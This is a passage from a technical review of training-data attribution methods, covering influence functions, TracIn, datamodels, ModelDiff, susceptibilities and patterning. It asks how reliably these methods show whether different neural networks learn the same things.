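This comparison doesn't use steep directions, and most of these methods retrain networks instead of relying on a first-order formula. They have worked well for comparing ways of training, each represented by thousands of networks, but less well for comparing individual networks, because the effect of removing one example varies so much between training runs.

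### How much the scores change between runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 1s on 1,000 MNIST images, and As from Bs on about 800 images from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. For each of 200 test images, they scored the influence of every training image. They then retrained the networks and repeated the scoring, changing only the initial parameters, the order of the training images, or the batch size (the number of images per training step).

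They compared several scores, including these five:

- Leave-one-out: retrain the network without the training image and record the change in loss on the test image.
- Influence functions: estimate that change from gradients and the Hessian.
- TracIn: multiply the two images' loss gradients together at several points saved during training, and add up the results.
- Representer points: compare the two images' activations in the last hidden layer, with a weight for the error on the training image.
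- Gradient cosine: measure the angle between the two images' loss gradients at the end of training.

The table gives the average correlation between the scores from two runs on MNIST.

| Score | Different initial parameters | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
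| Representer points | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Researchers often judge other scores by how well they agree with leave-one-out, but leave-one-out was nearly as unstable as influence functions. Of the 100 training images with the highest leave-one-out scores in one run, only about 19 were also in the top 100 of a run with different initial parameters, compared with 10 expected by chance. On CoMNIST, neither leave-one-out nor influence functions had a correlation above 0.014.

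Karthikeyan and Søgaard kept the initial parameters the same when they retrained, so a leave-one-out score measures a real effect of removing an image. But the removal changes every training step after the point where the network would first have seen the image, so the score includes all the side effects of those changes, which can be quite different in another run.

A score can be stable across training runs and still be wrong. Representer points and gradient cosine probably reflect how similarly the network processes two images, which can be consistent in every run even if removing one image from the training data has no effect on the network's output for the other. To test whether scores are correct, Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small mark to 100 training images from one class and gave them the label of the other class. A good score should identify these images as the cause when the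 network misclassifies marked test images. After averaging over 20 networks, all the scores they tried did so on MNIST, but only TracIn and gradient cosine did on CoMNIST. Representer points failed on CoMNIST even though their averages were very stable.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained small networks on part of MNIST with different random seeds and compared which training images each score selected as influential. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was low for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. They also compared two runs that differed only in the order of the first two images of one class. The image that came first in one run had a high influence score in that run and a much lower one in the other.

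The two papers seem to disagree about TracIn, possibly because there are two versions of it. The stable figures in the table are for the version that uses only saved checkpoints. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard followed the loss through every training step, the correlation between runs with different data orders was only 0.35.

Panda and colleagues also argue that an average can hide important differences. If removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, and removing another raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten, both have an average effect of 0.1 points. But someone who retrains only once will probably notice no change after removing the second. Their score, f-INE, measures how easily one could tell runs with the example from runs without it, given the usual variation. They estimate it from the steps of a single run. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, f-INE scores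 varied 64 percent less across three runs than those of LESS, a method related to TracIn. This is a clear improvement, but it comes from a small test on one model.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues avoid depending on any single run. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts a trained network's output on one test example from which training examples were included:

predicted output = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

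Here d is the number of training examples, and sₙ is 1 if example n was in the training set and 0 if it was not. The weight wₙ is the predicted effect of including example n. To find the weights, they:

1. train a network on a random half of the training set;
2. record its margin on the test example, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class;
3. repeat this for many random halves;
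4. fit the weights to the recorded margins by least squares, with a penalty that favours weights of zero.

The same networks can be used to fit the datamodel for every test example, so 10,000 datamodels need no more network training than one. But the method needs many networks. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000, each on a random half of the training set. Each network took 17 seconds to train on an A100 graphics processor, so training all of them on one processor would take about 59 days.

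On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Each actual margin was an average over 100 networks trained on the same half, so this figure doesn't show how well a datamodel predicts a single network. When the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen by various methods rather than at random, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge having little explanation for why a linear formula works so well.

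The size of the random subsets affects which influential training images the method finds. If a test photograph shows a plane against a blue sky and the training set contains many similar photographs, leaving out a few makes no difference, so each gets a weight near zero even if the group as a whole is important. Small subsets often leave out most of the group, which reveals its effect. Large subsets are better for finding the two or three training images that an unusual photograph may depend on. A comparison of two networks should use the same subset size for both, and preferably be repeated with other sizes.

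### Finding where two ways of training differ

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, use datamodels to compare two learning algorithms, meaning two complete recipes for turning data into a network. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test example under each recipe, and scale each list of weights to length 1.
2. For each test example, subtract from the first recipe's list its component along the second recipe's list. The remainder is called the residual.
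3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the residuals vary most across the test set. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples.
4. Look at the test examples whose residuals lie closest to one of these directions, and guess what feature they share.
5. Add that feature to other test images and check whether it affects one recipe's networks more than the other's.

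A made-up example has only two training images, a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web. For some test photograph, the first recipe's scaled weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the second's are (1, 0). The first list's component along the second is (0.6, 0), and subtracting it leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). Only the web photograph has a nonzero weight in the residual, so webs would be a reasonable guess for step 4.

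One can check a direction u before looking at any images by computing, for each recipe, the sum of the squared dot products of u with every datamodel. If the sum is large for the first recipe and small for the second, making the training examples in u more or less common should change the first recipe's outputs more than the second's. Shah and colleagues prove this for datamodels that predict the outputs perfectly.

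The first experiment compared two training recipes on photographs of 17 kinds of animal. One recipe used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, and the other did not. The researchers trained 120,000 networks with each. One of the directions led to test images of spiders on webs. When the researchers laid a web pattern over random test images, the average confidence in "spider" rose by 15 percentage points for the networks with augmentation and by 1 point for those without. With a fainter web, the increases were 11 points and 1 point. The networks with augmentation relied more on this background clue, but they were also more accurate overall (89 percent against 82).

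The second experiment used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto different backgrounds. Some networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, and the others started from scratch. Pre-training changed which misleading clues the networks relied on. A yellow patch raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12 points for the networks that started from scratch and lowered it by 4 points for the pre-trained ones. Human faces in the background raised it by as much as 4 points for the pre-trained networks and made little difference to the others.

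Step 5 is the most convincing part of the method because it measures the feature's effect directly and would expose a bad datamodel. It also relies on human judgement. Shah and colleagues note that for any two different recipes, someone could construct an invisible change to the images that affects only one of the recipes, so they ask for features that occur naturally in the data and mean something to people.

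The method also partly addresses the objection that a comparison may show only that two networks behave alike. Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the test examples on which the two recipes usually gave the same answer. Five of their six directions hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.977 between the old and new versions. The sixth, for human faces, had a cosine of 0.74. Comparing the networks' answers could not have found any of these differences. However, networks that choose the same class can still differ in confidence, and datamodels use that information.

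ModelDiff is designed to find differences, whereas Wentworth wanted to know what networks have in common. To measure similarity, Shah and colleagues suggest the cosine between the two recipes' datamodels for the same test example, which is 0.6 in the spider example. By this measure, ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more similar to smaller pre-trained networks, ResNet-18, than to ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, networks of different widths with the same learning rate and batch size were more similar than networks of the same width with different settings. In both cases, how the networks were trained mattered more than their size. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that architecture has a small effect, but these results support it only weakly because all the networks belong to one family.

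A cosine can also be high because the training set contains near-copies of test images. Ilyas and colleagues asked people to compare CIFAR-10 test images with the training images that had the largest weights. For about 10 percent of the test images, most of the reviewers judged that some training image showed the same scene. Almost any learner would rely on a near-copy, even a program that only looks up the most similar picture. A useful baseline would be the cosine between a network's datamodels and those of such a program.

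### Whether data affect small and large models alike

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, made much larger changes to the data. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten training distributions. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or scientific articles, and four came from automatic selection methods, including one designed to choose text that would make the model worse. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training data that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

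In general, models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those with 760 million, although they used 175 times less computation. (An appendix gives 80 million parameters and 85 times less computation for what appears to be the same comparison.) The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, still tracked the largest on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. On some tests, the small models' losses were informative even when their answers were no better than guesses, presumably because improvements too small to change an answer can still lower the loss.

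This helps anyone who wants to test training data with less compute, but it is only limited evidence that the models learned the same things. A model trained on software documentation will probably be bad at finishing stories whatever its size. The models also shared one basic design, and with only ten training distributions, the deliberately harmful one could account for much of the correlation. Agreement was less consistent on individual questions. The small and large models' losses rose and fell together on most questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but on fewer of those in SQuAD.

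Khaddaj and colleagues then computed TRAK scores for individual training examples from image classifiers of different widths, and used the scores to predict the widest network's losses after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 at best and fell only to 0.19 when the scores came from networks about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the predictions got much worse only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

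The fall from 0.21 to 0.19 is small, but 0.21 is already low. The scores capture only a small part of how the data affect the network, and this part may be what networks share most easily, such as a reliance on images that look alike. A better method might capture effects that small networks do not share with large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues say that future methods may behave differently, and attribute the low correlation partly to the randomness of retraining.

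### Averaging and larger changes

Influence scores from two runs of the same network can be almost unrelated, yet models that differ greatly in size respond to data in similar ways. Averaging over runs and making larger changes to the data explain most of the difference between these results.

Suppose the score in each run is the sum of a part common to all runs and noise that is independent from run to run. If the scores from two single runs have a correlation of r, then two averages over k runs each should have a correlation of

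kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is a standard formula from the theory of psychological tests. Karthikeyan and Søgaard didn't use it, but they compared averages over two separate sets of 20 networks, so we can check the formula against their results.

| Score and dataset | Single runs, measured | Averages of 20, from the formula | Averages of 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points, CoMNIST | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
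| TracIn, MNIST | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-out, MNIST | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out, CoMNIST | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions, MNIST | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

Averaging works about as well as the formula predicts for representer points, less well for leave-one-out on MNIST, and not at all for influence functions. One possible reason is that dividing by a curvature close to zero can make the scores enormous in some runs, and a few such runs would dominate any average. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also found that these scores were very sensitive to small changes in the damping, which fits this explanation. For leave-one-out on CoMNIST, the formula implies that reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take over 2,000 runs per average, and the measured results suggest it would take even more.

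Larger changes to the data are easier to detect because the effect grows with the number of examples removed, while the noise stays about the same. If removing one image changes an output by 0.01 and rerunning the training changes it by 0.1, the noise hides the effect in a single run. Removing 100 such images together would change the output by 1 if their effects add up. This may be why, in the experiment with marked images, averaged influence functions picked out the 100 marked MNIST images as a group, although the same kind of score was close to useless for ranking individual images.

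Datamodels combine the two remedies. Each CIFAR-10 training image was in the training sets of about half of the 300,000 networks, so its weight is essentially the difference between two averages of about 150,000 outputs each. If a single network's output has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two networks has an error of about 1.4σ, while the difference between the two averages has an error of about 0.004σ. Fewer networks may be enough in practice. On the bird photographs, Shah and colleagues found that datamodels from 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those from 50,000.

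In the language experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues trained only one model of each size on each distribution. They didn't need to average over runs because moving from Wikipedia to scientific articles changes the loss far more than a new random seed would. They also averaged the loss over whole test sets to remove some of the noise in individual answers.

### What this implies for two single networks

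Averaging over runs is the right approach for comparing two recipes, but a datamodel averaged over thousands of seeds would not show whether two particular networks happened to rely on different cues, such as shape and colour. Shah and colleagues want to average out such differences because they are interested only in those that come from the recipe, whereas Wentworth's test compares two particular networks.

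Measurement error also doesn't explain all the variation between runs. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom's method predicted the effect of dropping data almost perfectly, so a single run can have a well-defined response to its data. Two runs of the same recipe may really depend on different examples. In that case, a low score between two architectures would be little evidence that the architectures differ, because two runs of one architecture would also get a low score.

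This problem may affect Wentworth's test less than it affects influence functions. His data change alters all the training images in a coordinated way, so it is more like removing a large group of images than removing one. The prediction also concerns the steep directions, where dividing by the curvature magnifies errors least. However, no one has measured how stable his test is between runs. The plain cosine in particular could be as unstable as influence functions, because shallow directions can dominate it.

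We can also compare two single networks by their training examples without retraining them. Suppose a network has one output, the correct answers on its training set change by small amounts dy, and the network can fit the new answers. The smallest parameter shift that fits them is J⁺dy, where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the parameter Jacobian. This shift changes the output on a test example by jJ⁺dy, where j is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Each entry of jJ⁺ therefore gives the effect of one training example's answer on the test output. This effect does not vanish at zero loss, unlike the first-order effect of removing the example.

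The toy networks abx and pqrx, trained on the inputs 1 and 2 with every parameter equal to 1, both give the list (0.6, 1.2) for the test input 3, although one has two parameters and the other has three. Moving the first network along its ridge to (2, ½) leaves the list unchanged. The two networks of the form abx₁ + cdx₂ that had different steepest directions both give (0.5, 1) for the training inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the test input (1, 1). In these examples, rescalings that would change the result of Wentworth's test don't affect the list. But the examples are easy because the training answers completely determine what the networks do on new inputs. When they don't, the list depends on the tangent kernel, and rescaling can change it.

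Khaddaj and colleagues compute nearly the same list in their version of TRAK, after compressing the gradients to save memory. They leave out the error weights that TRAK normally includes. In a very confident network many of them are zero, which made the predictions much worse. Leaving them out also removes the extra weight on a few misclassified images, which was a likely source of trouble in Wentworth's trial. But the pseudo-inverse still divides by small singular values, so the list may need damping. Khaddaj and colleagues average the list over eight networks in their image experiments.

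A reasonable experiment would train about ten networks of each of two architectures on the same data, compute these lists for a set of test images, and compare the cosines between networks of the same architecture with those between networks of different architectures. If both sets of cosines are similar and high, architecture makes little difference to which examples the networks rely on. If the cosines within an architecture are already close to zero, the tester can't learn anything about architecture from the comparison, and needs either larger changes to the data or a form of averaging that stays close to a single network.

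## Averaging the response over nearby parameters

One way to average while staying close to a single network is to sample many parameter settings near the trained ones. This also avoids the problem of the ridge, where many settings fit the altered data equally well and there is no unique new optimum. A probability distribution over nearby settings still has a well-defined average, and so the change in that average is well defined too.

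*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for studying language models. It defines a susceptibility as the rate at which such an average changes as the data shift. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Let θ* be the trained parameters. The method gives each nearby setting θ a probability proportional to

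exp(−βL(θ) − ½γ|θ − θ*|²)

where β controls how strongly a high loss counts against a setting, and γ how strongly distance from θ* does. (The papers write nβ for what is called β here.) Next, choose an observable φ, which can be any number computed from the parameters, and write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the distribution. If a small share ε of the training data is replaced with data from another source, such as legal text, ⟨φ⟩ changes. The susceptibility is

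χ = (1/β) d⟨φ⟩/dε, taken at ε = 0

Nobody has to sample a second distribution for the altered data. Let ΔL be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, so that the loss on the mixture is L + εΔL. Raising ε multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−βεΔL), which contributes −β⟨φΔL⟩ to the derivative. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and rescaling them contributes +β⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by β gives

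χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The susceptibility is therefore minus the covariance of φ and ΔL under the original distribution. It is large if settings with a high φ also tend to do unusually well or badly on the new data. If φ is the loss on a test example and the data change adds weight to one training example, the susceptibility is a form of influence function that needs no inverse Hessian.

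Baker and colleagues draw the parameter settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the parameters slightly downhill and slightly back towards θ*, and adds random noise. They ran four such chains of 100 steps for each part of the network they studied. For four small language models, this took 16 A100 processors 50 hours each. They estimate the cost for one saved copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at about $5,000. They acknowledge that successive draws are correlated and the effect of the sampler's hyperparameters is poorly understood.

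### The quadratic case

With a quadratic loss, this average gives back the inverse-Hessian formula. The derivation and the two examples in this subsection are not from Baker and colleagues. Near a minimum with Hessian H, the distribution is a Gaussian with covariance (βH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Take each parameter in turn as the observable, and suppose that ΔL is roughly linear near θ*, with gradient g. The covariance of the parameters with ΔL is then (βH + γI)⁻¹g, so the average parameters shift by

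dθ = βχε = −(H + (γ/β)I)⁻¹ gε

For a change dx in the training inputs, gε becomes (∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx. The result is the parameter response with damping λ = γ/β.

Baker and colleagues used γ = 300 and β = 30, which corresponds to a heavy damping of 10. In the one-parameter example with curvature 4, where raising the input from 2 to 2.02 shifted θ by −0.03, this damping would reduce the shift to −0.0086. On a ridge, the average response is unique only because the γ term favours parameters near θ*. The response still depends on where along the ridge training stopped, and rescaling the parameters still changes it.

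The two methods differ more at degenerate minima. Suppose the loss is w⁴ and the data change adds εw to it. The minimum moves to −(ε/4)^⅓, which is −0.1 for ε = 0.004 and −0.01 for an ε a thousand times smaller. No first-order formula can describe this, and the pseudo-inverse drops the direction. With β = 1 and no γ term, the average of w shifts linearly, by about −0.34ε.

Averaging also makes reweighting informative at zero loss. Extra weight on an example doesn't move the optimum there to first order, but it narrows the distribution over nearby parameters in the directions that matter for that example, which changes the average of an observable such as the loss.

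### One component at a time

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a network near its trained parameters. It depends on the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If halving ε shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^c as ε approaches zero, the coefficient is c. For the loss w², halving ε shrinks the width of the allowed region by a factor of √2, so the coefficient is ½. If the data fix all d parameters of a network, the coefficient is d/2, and every flat or nearly flat direction lowers it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimate it with the same kind of sampling, as β(⟨L⟩ − L(θ*)).

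Baker and colleagues apply this to a language model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, the observable is the increase in loss when only that head's parameters move. The average increase, multiplied by β, estimates the head's learning coefficient, so the susceptibility shows roughly how that coefficient would change with the data.

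The smallest data change considered here gives extra weight to one token in its context. The susceptibilities of all heads to all such changes form a matrix with a row for each head and a column for each token. A negative entry suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make the token less likely. A positive entry suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

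Their model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, and they sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They used principal component analysis to split each layer's part of the matrix into patterns, each pairing a combination of heads with a combination of tokens. The first pattern accounted for 95.34 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99.14 percent in the second. It involved all the heads about equally and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends.

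The second pattern accounted for only 1.83 and 0.39 percent, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps to predict "cat" after the next "the". Earlier researchers had identified its heads by other means, so this separation is a check on the method. The third pattern partly matched heads that predict closing brackets.

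### The same patterns in separately trained networks

Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds. In all four models, the second pattern gave positive weights to the heads of the induction circuit, although these were different heads in each model. In the table, 0:4 means head 4 of the first layer.

| Model | Heads that attend to the previous token | Head that attends to the current token | Induction heads |
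|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This is close to what Wentworth wanted. The individual parts of the networks don't correspond, but their responses to data can be used to identify the same function in each. But the comparison covers only four runs of one small architecture and requires already knowing which heads to look for.

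Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the same four models by drawing maps in which tokens with similar susceptibilities lie close together. They found the overall layout remarkably similar across seeds. In every map, a "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces stuck out from the main body, but its development differed. The fin's tokens separated from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. The researchers compared the maps, and curves of average susceptibility, by eye and didn't compute a similarity score.

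With both layers combined, the first pattern already explained 98.81 percent of the variance after 900 of the 50,000 training steps, well before the induction circuit formed, and it explained 95.19 percent at the end. If two networks share this pattern, their matrices will look nearly identical whether or not they share anything else, so a simple score could easily mislead.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes more quantitatively. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and removed the uniform pattern. They then linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities and looked for groups with few links to the outside. They found 510 such groups, including sentence openings, exponents in mathematics and left brackets in function calls. Half matched features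 that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of a larger Pythia model. The groups also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

However, some of this agreement probably comes from the text. Gordon and colleagues show that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to statistical patterns in the data, and the weights depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore have similar susceptibilities in any model. Separation between groups is more informative about a model, because the model must respond to whatever distinguishes them.

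### How far the sampled parameters may move

The averages are meaningful only if networks with the sampled parameters still behave like the trained network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that in Pythia-1B they often don't. With its standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the loss had almost no effect on which parameters were sampled.

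They therefore confined the draws to a region where predictions stay the same, and compared the results with a circuit for matching brackets that they had separately identified by intervening on the model. They measured all 144 components (attention heads and the blocks between them) at 154 points in training. When the total curvature of a component's loss changed, the component's causal effect on the predictions tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence that the method can identify what each component does.

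Ji and colleagues also separated the part of the learning coefficient that comes from curvature from the part that comes from higher derivatives. The higher-order part entered the estimate when the sampler left the safe region. They did not study susceptibilities, but the same may well hold for them. If so, averaging over draws that stay close enough to be trusted may add little to the damped inverse-Hessian formula.

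### Patterning

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse. Let χ now stand for the whole matrix of components against data, dh for a list of small changes in the weights of the training examples, and dμ for the resulting changes in the components' averages. Leaving out constant factors, dμ = χ dh. To produce a chosen dμ, they use the smallest data change that does so:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

If dμ is one of the matrix's own combinations of components, dh is simply the pattern over the data that is paired with it.

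Like patterning, Wentworth's test works backward, from dθ to the smallest dx that would cause it. But it alters the inputs to move the parameters in a given direction, while patterning reweights examples to reach target averages for whole components. Wang and Murfet also retrained networks on the changed data to check the prediction, which nobody has reported doing for Wentworth's test.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly associated with it by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier and more strongly, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. This is not very surprising, since most of these tokens continue a repeated sequence, and training without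 them does little to reward predicting repetition.

The second experiment is a much better test. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by only checking that the two numbers are equal. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it uses.

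They measured the susceptibility of the whole network to each training example in 30 networks that ranged from pure counting to correct nesting. The examples that constrained one kind of network much more than the other were of two recognisable types, nearly nested strings and strings with nearly equal counts. They then generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

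| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra nearly nested strings | 0.004 |
| With extra nearly equal strings | 0.497 |

The nearly nested strings made every network count, as predicted. The nearly equal strings moved the average in the predicted direction, but they did so by lowering the learning coefficient in both kinds of network, most in the nesting ones. They had been predicted to raise it in the counting networks. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear formula.

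This experiment is also evidence against the objection that comparing responses can only detect equal behaviour. The two kinds of network give the same answers on all the training data, but their susceptibilities to that data differ enough to guide a successful intervention. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same inversion to remove biases from reward models, which score answers according to human preferences.

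### Data changes with a physical meaning

When the data come from a physical system, a data change can be a change in a physical quantity. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on random 16 × 16 grids in which the occupied squares always form a connected path from bottom to top. The data change was a small shift in density, the probability that a square is occupied before the researchers discard grids without a path.

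They looked separately at squares that had to be occupied for a path to exist. The susceptibilities for these squares suggested that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained the network on data weighted towards low or high densities, it did learn faster from the sparser data. In a second experiment, on a network that predicts the motion of colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network became able to handle collisions.

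Hitchcock and colleagues used the method to choose data and follow training, but physical parameters would also suit comparisons between networks, because a change in density, for example, is the same for any network. A dx computed from one network's input gradients can change pixels that the other network doesn't use.

### Whether similar responses show equivalent networks

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, asked when two networks are in the same state of training. The criterion was that they should respond alike when training continues after the same disturbance. Truong altered the training procedure rather than the data, and measured the networks' responses directly instead of using a first-order formula.

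The networks were one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. Truong used each random seed for two runs, one with a weight decay of 0.5 and one with 1.0. Truong took 114 checkpoints (saved copies of a network during training) from ten new seeds and sorted them into groups with similar weight size and training loss. The disturbance tripled the weight decay for 200 steps. For each checkpoint, Truong trained one copy with the disturbance and one without, on identical batches, and recorded the difference in the logarithm of their test loss after 500 steps. Repeating this three times with different batches showed how much the response varied by chance.

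The responses were highly reproducible. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93.4 percent of the variance that remained after removing the effects of seed and run, with a 95 percent interval of 89.4 to 96.7. Chance variation between repeats accounted for the rest. The checkpoint share fell to 59 percent after 1,000 steps and 53 percent after 2,000. A network's response to a disturbance is therefore a measurable property of the network, at least over a short period.

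Truong then asked whether one can recognise networks with similar responses without disturbing them. Truong computed 15 descriptors of each checkpoint from its weights, activations and gradients. Weight size, training loss and test loss predicted most of these descriptors well. Within a run, the remaining variation in the descriptors still predicted whether a checkpoint would respond more or less than that run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fit.

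Truong then matched each checkpoint to the most similar one from a run with a different seed and the other weight decay. The first matching used only weight size and the two losses, and the second also used the descriptors. Adding the descriptors reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1 percent.

Truong's placebo shows that most of this apparent improvement needed no information about the response beyond what weight size and loss already provide. The placebo kept the part of each descriptor that weight size and loss could predict and shuffled the rest between seeds, which destroyed any further link to the response. Over 100 shuffles, the median improvement was still 12.9 percent, and 30 percent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real descriptors.

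Truong's explanation is that a set of numbers can predict something even if the distances between those numbers aren't meaningful. Suppose two descriptors have the values (100, 1) for one network, (110, 1) for a second and (100, 5) for a third, and only the second descriptor affects the response. Anyone who knows this can predict the responses perfectly. But the irrelevant first descriptor dominates the distances, so the first network's nearest neighbour is the third, which responds differently.

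The negative result is weaker than the positive one. When Truong added an artificial signal to check the matching test's sensitivity, the test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the signal measured in the real descriptors, so the test could have missed a weak shared signal. Every match also paired networks with different weight decays, so tripling the decay was twice as large a disturbance in one network as in the other. The study covers only one small task and one architecture.

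The main lesson for Wentworth's test is that steep directions could be informative within each network without making a similarity score between networks meaningful. The study also provides a useful control, a placebo that keeps whatever the networks' losses and weight sizes can explain, and a match score should beat it. However, Truong suggests describing networks by how they respond to several disturbances rather than by passive measurements, and Wentworth's test is at least a step in that direction.

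### A test between networks

No one seems to have used susceptibilities to carry a data change from one network to another and score the result. The algebra for doing so is straightforward, though it does not come from any of these papers:

1. Compute a susceptibility matrix for each network on the same list of tokens or images.
2. Remove the uniform pattern from both.
3. Take one of network A's remaining combinations of components, and find the smallest reweighting dh of the data that produces it.
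4. Apply dh to B's matrix, and see whether the response lies along one of B's own leading combinations.

The networks can have different numbers of components, because both matrices refer to the same data. In the singular value decomposition of A's matrix, dh is proportional to one of A's patterns over the data. B's response lies exactly along one of B's combinations if dh overlaps with exactly one of B's patterns. The two patterns don't have to be the same, because dh can contain changes that none of B's components respond to. Such changes could make up most of dh, since there are far more tokens than components. Two networks could match perfectly even if their patterns barely overlap, so a tester should also report the cosine between dh and B's pattern.

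The parenthesis networks would be a good first test because researchers already know which rule each one uses. They could compute one susceptibility per training example for each whole network, then correlate these lists between networks. If the correlation measures shared learning, it should be higher for two networks that both check nesting than for a pair in which one checks nesting and the other counts, even when the first two have different architectures.
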